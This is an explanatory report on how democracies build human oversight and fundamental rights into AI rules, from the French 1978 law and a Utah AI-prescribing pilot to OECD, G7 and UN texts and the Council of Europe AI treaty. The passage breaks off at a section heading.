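# Human oversight and fundamental rights as a common basis for AI regulation in democracies

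## What human oversight, fundamental rights and democratic values mean in AI rules

Democratic governments have made human oversight and respect for fundamental rights central requirements of their rules on artificial intelligence (AI). They usually add a third requirement, that AI systems must not damage democratic institutions. These requirements recur in intergovernmental declarations, a treaty of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the European Union), the EU's AI Act of 2024, and national statutes and administrative guidance elsewhere.

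Human oversight means that a person can monitor an AI system, understand its output, and override or stop it. Fundamental rights are entitlements, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing, that a person holds against the state and sometimes against companies. In the legal texts, democratic values cover free elections, open public debate, the separation of powers and the independence of judges.

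Suppose a city uses software to score each income support claim for fraud risk. An official sees the score, and one claimant loses her payments. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) already listed social welfare entitlements, along with credit ratings and insurance premiums, among the assessments in which computers were taking over work from human discretion.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, including risks to fundamental rights. Oversight is therefore a means of protecting those rights, and the paper measures its effectiveness by how much rarer and less severe it makes harm. By this measure, an official who opens every file but never catches a wrongful benefit cut is not providing effective oversight.

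Both the outcome and the procedure have to respect rights. If the software flags claimants of foreign origin more often and the city has no good reason for it, the city has discriminated, no matter how many officials reviewed the scores. Democratic values concern more than the treatment of individual claimants. Suppose the software vendor sets the threshold for a fraud investigation and the elected council cannot find out what it is. Perhaps no claimant could show in court that this harmed her personally, but the council has lost control of a policy for which voters hold it responsible.

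### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight rely on the metaphor of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". People use the first phrase loosely, for a worker labelling training examples as well as for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

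Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs can look almost identical on an official's screen. The official is in the loop if a claimant's payments stop only once he clicks "confirm", and on the loop if they stop after ten days unless he clicks "object". Approval and a limited time to veto are neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, on the best-known scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. Baum and Laux argue that the scale hides a difference in kind between these two levels. If the official falls ill or has four hundred files waiting, the claimant keeps her payments under the approval design but loses them under the veto design.

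A person who must sign off on a decision is "in the loop" even if they sign without thinking, so the term doesn't indicate how good the oversight is. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They place this role "on the loop", outside the decision process, and conclude that a well-prepared supervisor there may protect people better than a clerk whose approval the process requires. On this reading, two European rules differ in kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which face stricter duties under the Act because of how they are used.

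Baum and Laux define oversight more narrowly than ordinary legal usage, which also counts approval of each decision by an official. They accept that one person can both approve decisions and oversee the system, but regard this as a design problem. An official who has to clear a queue of cases is part of the system he is supposed to oversee. After some years with the software, his idea of what fraud looks like may come from its scores, and his review is then no longer independent of the software's assessment. They propose a separate overseer at a higher level of the organisation, and tools that show the official where his judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

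Supervision also differs in when it happens. It is synchronous when a person can act before a decision takes effect, even if that means holding a batch of decisions for a day. It is asynchronous when the person reviews logs or samples afterwards, which can improve later decisions but comes too late for the one already made. Baum and Laux call it anticipatory when people set limits in advance, such as barring the software from using a claimant's postcode, and revise them as they learn how the system behaves.

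### The prescribing pilot in Utah

A medical experiment in Utah goes through most of these forms within a year. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that its AI could issue first prescriptions for acne to adults in the state without an office visit. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the programme has three stages of physician review, and two other outlets describe these stages in detail.

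According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same three stages, but with one physician at the start, daily reviews in the middle stage, and a weekly sample at the end. The difference in the middle stage matters because a patient prescribed the wrong cream could wait up to a week for a physician to notice under the ABC News account, but up to a day under ASCO's.

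In Baum and Laux's terms, the physicians start "in the loop", since no prescription is issued without them, and then move to the asynchronous form of "on the loop". By the last stage, according to the company's figures, no doctor looks at most prescriptions. Only anticipatory control remains for those patients. The AI can choose only among treatment pathways approved in advance, offers no oral drugs, and does not treat severe acne.

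The company says that each move to a looser stage requires written approval from the state, no serious adverse events, and 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians. The agreement threshold looks easy to meet, because Nolla already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. High agreement may also partly reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The physicians in the first stage work independently of each other, but they review a prescription that the AI has already written. One member of the physician team, Zaid Fadul, is also the company's chief medical adviser.

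Public institutions provide a level of oversight above the physicians, without monitoring individual outputs in real time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Regulators and governments form wider layers around all three. Regulators can inspect a system or withdraw permission for it, and parliaments can change the law. Courts can undo a decision or award damages, but only if someone brings a case.

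Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, may agree to adjust existing rules for a particular AI product for a limited period. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, it must do so together with the agency that regulates the product's industry. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a twelve-month contract between the office, the state's licensing division and the company Nolla. It expressly denies that the state endorses or approves Nolla's use of AI, although headlines described the arrangement as an approval. The contract also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service, and patients can still sue under every law that the contract does not waive.

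The public bodies do not always agree. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state urging it to suspend an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply a day later, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Federal rules may also apply. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

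### Which rights, in which kind of law

Gerke's objection concerns the rank of the legal instrument behind a rule, which limits how far the rule protects people. Soft law consists of principles that governments agree on but courts cannot enforce directly. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, are soft law. A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves each state to choose how to meet them.

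Legislatures pass statutes, and courts apply them to individual cases. The EU legislates mainly through directives, which every member state has to turn into national law, and regulations, which apply directly. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations. The executive issues administrative rules, usually under powers that a statute grants, and a new government can often replace them faster than it could repeal a law. Utah's contract with Nolla falls under administrative rules, but it is unusual because it loosens duties for one company, while most such rules add duties for everyone.

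The claimant can usually go to court if her city has broken a statute. OECD principles are not legally binding, so if the city has broken one of those, she can complain publicly but cannot sue on that basis. Whether she can bring a case under a treaty depends on whether her country lets people rely on it in national courts and whether the treaty has a court of its own.

The rights also go by different names. "Human rights" is the usual term in international law, and treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights protect them for everyone within a state's jurisdiction, citizen or not. A person who has exhausted the national courts can take a complaint under that convention to the European Court of Human Rights. "Fundamental rights" is the EU's term for the rights in its Charter, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The two lists overlap heavily,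 but the Charter has a separate right to the protection of personal data, which the Convention covers only through the right to private life. Countries outside Europe tend to speak of constitutional rights, which protect against much the same abuses and depend on a national constitution and its judges.

### From the French law of 1978 to AI rules

The idea that a machine should not decide alone about a person is almost fifty years old. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to France, where the press revealed in the 1970s that the government planned to link its files on every citizen through a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI. The scandal led to a data protection law in 1978. Its drafters addressed not only databases but also automated decisions, which were still mostly in the future. They had read about "crime coefficients"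 in the United States. They conceded that human decisions are fallible too, but feared that people faced with a computer would avoid responsibility.

Under the bill as the French Sénat adopted it, an automated profile of a person could not be the sole basis for an administrative or private decision that assessed human behaviour. The rule for court judgments omitted the word "sole", so a judge could not rest a judgment on such a profile at all. This stricter rule appears to protect the judicial office as well as the defendant. The next article gave everyone a right to know and to contest the information and the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

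The other two commitments, to fundamental rights and democratic values, were there from the start. Article 1 of the *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1978) forbids computing to harm human identity, human rights, private life, or individual or public liberties. A document before the Sénat in the same session warned that computing could become a first-rate weapon for a police state, and complained that the government's bill was meant less to protect liberties than to give automated processing an institutional footing. The law also set up a regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), whose first annual report covers its work from December 1978.

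For years, hardly any other country copied the French rule on decisions, and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, did not cover the subject. In 1995, Article 15 of an EU directive required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or conduct. In the drafting papers, the European Commission worried that results from sophisticated software seem objective and that human decision-makers may give them too much weight, a problem known as automation bias.

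Bygrave interpreted "solely" in Article 15 in a practical way. A decision counts as automated if no person actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes official, even if a named official formally made it. But he found the remedy weak, because someone who successfully objected could make the organisation review its criteria critically, but the organisation was free to keep them.

The GDPR took over the rule on automated decisions as Article 22 in 2016. A 2018 revision of Convention 108 added a version for the treaty's members, which bars subjecting a person to a purely automated decision with significant effects "without having his or her views taken into consideration". In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio see the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions as a way to bring constitutional values into data law. Article 22 applies to a decision about one person, while Article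 14 of the AI Act adds an earlier duty that applies to the system before it has scored anyone.

### Who can stop the benefit cut

Several people in the city could in principle help the claimant. The official could refuse to act on the score, if he has the time and authority and the software shows him more than a number. A manager who studies a month of cases might see that the system keeps flagging the same neighbourhood, and switch the system off. The data protection authority could investigate, a court could restore the payments, and the council could cancel the contract. Only the official, or someone else who must act before the payments can stop, can prevent this claimant's loss, while the others can repair it afterwards or prevent later ones.

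The cut affects more rights than privacy. The city's profiling engages her rights to data protection and private life, and if the score tracks origin or disability, it also engages her right to equal treatment. She is entitled to a fair procedure too, but it is hard to contest a score that nobody explains. The payment itself is also legally protected. The Strasbourg court has treated welfare benefits to which a person has a legal claim as possessions, and the EU Charter recognises an entitlement to social security benefits.

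American law addressed the timing of review before any of the European texts on automated decisions did. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, because a person with no other income cannot wait for an appeal. The fraud score can create the same risk by stopping payments before an appeal is heard. An official who can question the score therefore has to review it before the payment date, and must have been told that he may reject it.

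## International declarations and how their wording has changed

Governments first agreed on common rules for AI in soft law. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organisation describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, called for a "capacity for human determination" and respect for human rights and democratic values. Courts cannot enforce it, so its effect depends largely on whether legislators borrow its wording and whether anyone checks what governments do after they adhere.

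### How the OECD makes soft law

In May 2018 the OECD's committee for digital policy agreed to set up an expert group, which came to include more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group had met four times by February 2019. The committee turned the group's work into a draft within weeks, and ministers adopted the text in May. A month later the leaders of the G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. The principles were not binding, which may be why authoritarian governments could welcome a call for democratic values.

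By 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had adhered to the OECD's AI recommendation, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Adherents are expected to "do their best" to implement a recommendation, but face no penalty if they don't. The OECD argues that this lets governments fit the principles to their own circumstances at a manageable pace. It also lets a government adhere without changing anything. Follow-up is slow, too. The committee first reported on implementation in 2024 and must report again by 2029, then at least every ten years. In the meantime, an OECD website collects AI policies from more than seventy governments.

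The definition of an AI system is probably the part of the OECD's wording that has had the greatest legal effect. Since November 2023, the OECD has defined the term as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, text, suggestion or decision. The Council of Europe's AI treaty repeats this definition almost word for word, and the OECD lists the EU, Japan and the United States among the other jurisdictions that use its definitions in their rules.

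A definition determines which systems a law covers. A fraud score that software infers from claimants' data is covered, but a program that stops payments whenever a form arrives late probably isn't, since it only applies a rule that people wrote. The principles are harder to turn into law because they use phrases such as "appropriate to the context", which a judge would struggle to apply without more detail.

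### The OECD principles of 2019 and 2024

Ministers revised the principles in May 2024, mainly in response to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the two versions clause by clause. These are the changes that matter most for oversight and rights:

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of principle 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
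| Human role (1.2) | "Human determination" | "Human agency and oversight", including against misuse and unintended uses |
| Disinformation (1.2 and 1.4) | No provision | Address it when AI amplifies it, while respecting freedom of expression |
| Explanations (1.3) | Plain information on factors and logic, so that people can challenge an outcome | Plain information "where feasible and useful", so that people can understand an output; other information for challenging it |
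| Stopping a system (1.4) | No provision | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission it |
| Traceability and risk management | Under safety (1.4) | Under accountability (1.5), with human rights among the listed risks |

The new heading of principle 1.2 is a smaller change than it seems, because the 2019 text, under a heading about fairness, already said that everyone who develops or operates AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

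The new description of the human role matters more. "Determination" suggests that a person decides, while "oversight" also covers a system that decides by itself under supervision. The 2024 wording therefore fits both human approval of every case and the "on the loop" designs that Baum and Laux describe. The phrase "human agency and oversight" had already appeared in April 2019 as the first requirement in an EU expert group's ethics guidelines, so the OECD has adopted wording from others as well as supplying it. Both versions of principle 1.2 mention the human role only as an example of a safeguard, which leaves room to choose a different one.

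The clause on stopping a system is more concrete. It applies when a system risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour", but it does not specify who must be able to intervene. A switch at the vendor's office would seem to satisfy the clause, even if the official who handles the claim has no access to it.

The OECD's change to its wording on explanations may be a step back for someone who has lost a benefit. In the 2019 text, the plain account of factors and logic was meant to help her challenge the result. In the current text, it is meant to help her understand the result, and is required only "where feasible and useful", while the information she needs for a challenge no longer has to be plain. Giardini and Fritz describe the opposite change, from understanding to challenging, but the current text does not support that reading.

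Moving clauses around can also distort comparisons between countries. Giardini and Fritz sort 74 types of regulatory requirement in national AI rules by the OECD principle they match. When they re-sorted the requirements after the OECD updated its principles, the share under accountability rose to 32%, with the largest increases in Canada and the United States, even though no country had changed its rules.

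### UNESCO's Recommendation and the G7

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, reached far more countries with its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its 193 member states, including China, adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. One of its principles is "human oversight and determination", which combines the OECD's old and new terms. Under this principle, people may cede control to AI in limited contexts but remain responsible for the outcome, and they should generally not leave life and death decisions to a machine. UNESCO also counts public oversight as human oversight, and its members declared that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This is stricter than anything in the OECD principles, though neither document can be enforced.

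The G7 is a much smaller group of seven large industrial democracies, in which the EU also takes part. Its members would seem the most likely to agree on democratic values, and in 2023 they did so without difficulty. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which digital ministers adopted in Japan that April, included a commitment to UN principles on business and human rights. According to a sentence quoted in *G7 leaders call for 'guardrails' on development of AI*, a message to a web standards mailing list, the ministers wanted AI policy to be "human centric" and based on democratic values, including the protection of human rights. In an annex on AI, the ministers also urged developing countries to adopt the OECD principles "in order to reinforce democratic values" (G7, 2023).

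Later G7 texts on AI have dropped that phrase. The table shows how often four expressions appear in three of them: the leaders' statement on AI adopted at Kananaskis, Canada (G7, 2025), excluding its annex; the ministers' declaration from Montréal (G7, 2025); and the ministers' declaration from Paris (G7, 2026).

| Text | Human-centric | Human rights | Democratic values | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
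| Leaders, 17 June 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministers, 9 December 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministers, 29 May 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counts like these are crude, since a text about helping small firms adopt AI has less reason to mention rights than one about regulation. The context in which human rights appear is more informative. In 2023 they were part of the basis for AI policy as a whole. In June 2025 the leaders promised to respect them when governments use AI. By December they were an example of the legal frameworks that AI should respect, and in May 2026 they appeared only in a passage on protecting children online. "Human-centric" has outlasted the other terms, possibly because it does not commit anyone to a specific right or procedure.

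The change of government in Washington in January 2025 can't be the only reason for the shift, although it is an obvious one because the G7 works by consensus. According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, G7 leaders made their first 24 commitments on AI in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, and 21 of them dealt with risks. In 2025, with Trump back in office, they made 47, and the emphasis had moved to opportunities. By then AI had become a large industry, and every member wanted a share of it.

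In the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023, the G7 also drew up principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched a framework for companies to report publicly on how they follow the code at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

The first version of the questionnaire had no separate section on human oversight. The closest questions covered how a company manages risk, trains its staff and handles incidents. The answers can show how a developer supervises its own work, but they reveal little about whether an official who uses the product can overrule it, which is what oversight usually requires in this context.

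In December 2025, the G7 ministers encouraged the OECD to provide guidance to help users understand the reports, which suggests that they were also hard to read. The G7 presented a revised framework in May 2026, and its ministers commended the framework and pointed to much broader participation by companies. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the leaders' texts from the Évian summit three weeks later did not mention the Hiroshima process at all.

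On 12 June, days before the G7 leaders met at Évian, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that this made the other members' dependence on the United States a leading topic of the discussion. The leaders agreed to share data and to seek impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Such standards could support human oversight, but they concern the testing of models more than the people who supervise them in use.

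### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of AI summits with a narrower purpose began in Britain in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) dealt mainly with the most capable models and the risk of catastrophic harm. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to it, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United States. They listed the protection of human rights and "appropriate human oversight" among the issues that need attention, but did not mention democratic values.

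At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore signed the leaders' declaration, but China did not. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) called for cooperation to protect democratic values, the rule of law and human rights.

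At the Paris summit in February 2025, fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the deadline for member states to approve the statement as a "non-binding instrument" was extended twice before all of them voted in favour, four days before the summit opened.

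A year later the United States did sign the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted in New Delhi. It now has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. They include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba as well as every member of the G7, so support for this text does not distinguish democracies from other states.

The declaration's content explains why so many signed it. It does not mention human rights, democratic values or human oversight. "Democratic" appears once, in the name of a charter on spreading access to AI resources, while "voluntary" appears ten times. India's government had delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

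Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that rules focused on speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also appealed to self-government, saying that AI policy must be local because people's needs are local, and that central control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control".

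He did not reject all regulation, and called frameworks that protect the public necessary for trust. His objection is stronger against an international regulator than against the texts governments have adopted, because the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 all leave implementation to each state. The United States is still a member of the OECD and took part in adopting the 2024 revision of its AI principles under the previous administration.

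Observers disagreed about the American signature. Brookings, an American think tank, suggested that it may show Washington is open to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the wide support proved how little the declaration would protect the public. Both can be right, since signing required no change in policy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, and told AFP that countries should turn such voluntary agreements into binding commitments. However, the New Delhi declaration contains no wording on rights or oversight that a later treaty could strengthen.

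### The UN Global Dialogue of July 2026

The mandate of the United Nations includes human oversight more firmly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. Its resolution lists seven subjects, including respect for human rights and "robust human oversight" of AI systems in compliance with international law. According to the United Nations' page for the event, the organisers grouped these subjects into four themes, one of which combines human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe cover only small groups of states, while people in poorer countries have had the least influence on the rules and are among the most exposed to harm.

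The organisers held six months of consultations before the first session and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups put safety first, and that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

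The rankings cannot show how much support human oversight has on its own, because the question grouped it with transparency and accountability in a single option. Human rights had a separate option. The question, reproduced in the OECD's submission (2026), let respondents choose up to four themes. Respondents also chose to take part, so the results don't represent public opinion in any country.

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, along with more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN human rights office and the World Bank led preparations for the session on rights and oversight. In the plenary, the EU described its approach as "grounded in international human rights law" (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Its statement did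 not mention human oversight, which the AI Act requires. The American speaker, an adviser from Kratsios's office, stressed adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue and wrote the summary. The United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they found that views were converging: the promise of AI, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. Under human rights, they singled out the protection of children from harm. They did not name human oversight in any of the four areas, although it had been part of a session title and had scored well in the consultation.

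The mandate still includes oversight, and the chairs did not negotiate the summary with governments, which reduces its political weight, as Global Partners Digital notes. The summary's wording should therefore not be read as a decision against oversight. It does suggest, however, that governments from every region find it easier to agree that AI must respect human rights than that a person must be able to overrule it. Giving a person that power soon raises the questions of who that person is and who pays for their time, while respect for human rights can remain a general principle.

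In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups have asked for the next session to base all its discussions on international human rights standards. That session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by ambassadors from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third session.

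## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, like the chairs' summary of the UN dialogue, supports human rights more firmly than human oversight. It requires states to protect human rights wherever AI affects them, but none of its 36 articles uses the phrase "human oversight".

The framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. In late October 2026 it did not yet bind anyone, because it had received only one of the five ratifications it needs.

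Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the treaty's text through its published drafts. In December 2020 an expert committee proposed a framework convention as one option. An ordinary convention would have set more concrete duties and given rights to individuals. The committee saw advantages in a framework convention because detailed rules might be premature, states would be more willing to accept broad ones, and rigid regulation might obstruct innovation.

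The member states then negotiated with the EU and eleven other states, including Canada, Japan and the United States. According to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. But the drafting group met in confidence, and critics whom Stoyanova cites complained that American participation weakened the safeguards and led to civil society being excluded from the drafting. Outsiders can't easily check whether the safeguards were weakened. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the secretariat told her they were not public. The Explanatory Report is therefore the main public guide to what the drafters meant, although it states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

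### What the treaty requires of states

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the final text of the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty places all its duties on states, and the strength of each duty depends on the verb used to state it.

| Articles | Subject | What each state must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human rights | Adopt or maintain measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its existing obligations |
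| 5 | Democracy and the rule of law | Adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, and that seek to protect public debate |
| 6 to 11 | Dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy | Implement these principles in a way that suits its own legal system |
| 12 and 13 | Reliability and safe innovation | Promote reliability "as appropriate"; it is "called upon" to enable supervised test environments |
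| 14 | Remedies | Ensure accessible and effective remedies, information for affected people and a way to complain |
| 15 | Procedural safeguards | Ensure effective safeguards where AI significantly affects rights; "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with AI |
| 16 | Risk and impact management | Adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks; assess whether some uses need a ban |
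| 23 and 24 | Follow-up | Consult the other parties and report to them |
| 26 | National oversight | Establish or designate an independent mechanism to oversee compliance |

Article 4 requires a state to check whether its existing human rights protections still work when software is used in making a decision. By design, it creates no new rights. Article 5 requires states to make an effort more than to achieve a result. The drafters conceded that "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition, so they listed features such as free elections, judicial independence and effective oversight of the executive. Article 5 also protects the effectiveness of democratic institutions, so a city council that cannot find out how a vendor set the threshold for fraud investigations has a problem of the kind it addresses.

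For the woman who lost her income support, Article 14 is the most useful provision. The state must ensure that relevant information about a system that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to the bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to her. The information must be enough for her to contest the decision and, in some cases, the use of the system itself. She must also have an effective way to complain to an authority. Article 14 is firmer than the OECD's 2024 wording on explanations.

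Article 16 applies before a system has caused harm, such as a lost payment, and for as long as the system is in use. The measures it requires must include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also include testing before first use and consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. The Council of Europe has developed HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing these systems' risks and impacts.

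A state must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Stoyanova shows that the first published draft, from June 2022, went further and provided for outright bans on systems with unacceptable risks. The negotiators dropped this scheme within about half a year. Under the final version, each state decides which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them.

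### Where human oversight appears

Article 8 calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that fit the context and the risk, but it does not specify who does the overseeing. The equally authentic French text uses the word *contrôle* and does not mention people either. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, oversight can consist of laws, ethical guidelines, audits, certification, tools for detecting bias, data protection authorities or awareness programmes. A state could probably comply with Article 8 by having a regulator audit its welfare software every year, even if no official had the power to reject any of the software's scores.

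Human oversight appears twice in the Explanatory Report. Paragraph 65 only encourages states to ensure that systems have effective and reliable oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight". A footnote links the idea to "human determination" and "human agency", terms the OECD used in 2019 and 2024.

Paragraph 103 explains the safeguards in Article 15 and is more demanding. Where a system takes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, effective safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight", with a person reviewing the decision before or after it is made. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its operator. The people who oversee it should have the competence, training and authority to do so. These requirements resemble Baum and Laux's description of a prepared overseer.

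However, the paragraph is only an example in a commentary, and it allows review after a decision has taken effect. The claimant's payments could stop weeks before an official looks at her file. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare benefits could not be stopped before a hearing.

Earlier drafts of the treaty gave people stronger rights. The drafts of June 2022 and early 2023 contained a right to human review, and the first also included a right of access to the relevant records. The July 2023 draft contained neither right, but it kept a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, an option to deal with a person instead. The final Article 15 only requires states to "seek to ensure" that people receive notice, "as appropriate for the context", and it omits the option of dealing with a person. Stoyanova points out that without notice,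 an affected person may never learn that there was a system to challenge.

### The cost of flexibility

Many of the treaty's duties require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can fulfil them with a new law or with measures it already has. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report describes the two as potentially "equally sufficient". Suitable measures include non-binding guidance, circulars and internal procedures. A state could therefore ratify the treaty without passing a new AI law, provided that its existing measures meet these duties.

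There is a good case for relying on existing law. Equality and data protection law already apply to software, and a country with strong rules gains little by enacting them again for AI. But the other parties to the treaty may find it hard to tell whether a government has reviewed its laws and found them adequate or has not reviewed them at all.

The measures must also be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how likely the harm is. The treaty has no list of high-risk uses, so each state has to weigh the risks for itself in areas such as policing, border control and welfare.

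Thresholds give states further discretion. The duty to document a system under Article 14 applies only if the system could "significantly affect" human rights, and the safeguards in Article 15 have a similar condition. People are entitled to the information they need to challenge a decision only if the system made or "substantially informed" it. Under paragraphs 101 and 102 of the Explanatory Report, each state decides how to apply the "significantly affect" threshold and how to define "substantially informed", consistently with human rights law.

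Two countries could use the same fraud software but apply this provision differently. One might treat the software's score as substantially informing the decision, because officials nearly always follow it. The other might treat it as one factor among several, because an official signs every decision. A claimant in the first country would receive enough information to contest the decision, while a claimant in the second might receive none under this provision. A signature given without real scrutiny could therefore reduce her protection.

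Stoyanova objects that human rights law does not normally divide harms into ordinary and significant ones. A person is entitled to a remedy even for a minor interference, although the procedure may be simpler. Her objection applies only to the treaty's additional duties, because Article 21 preserves all existing rights, including the remedies claimants already have.

Countries cannot opt out of individual articles. The only reservation available is for federal countries, whose central governments may accept the duties in line with the constitutional division of powers. The central government remains bound, but on matters that belong to the states or provinces, it has to inform them of the treaty's provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the federal government would have to recommend the treaty's safeguards to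 Utah but would not have to impose them on matters within Utah's jurisdiction.

### Public bodies, companies and exclusions

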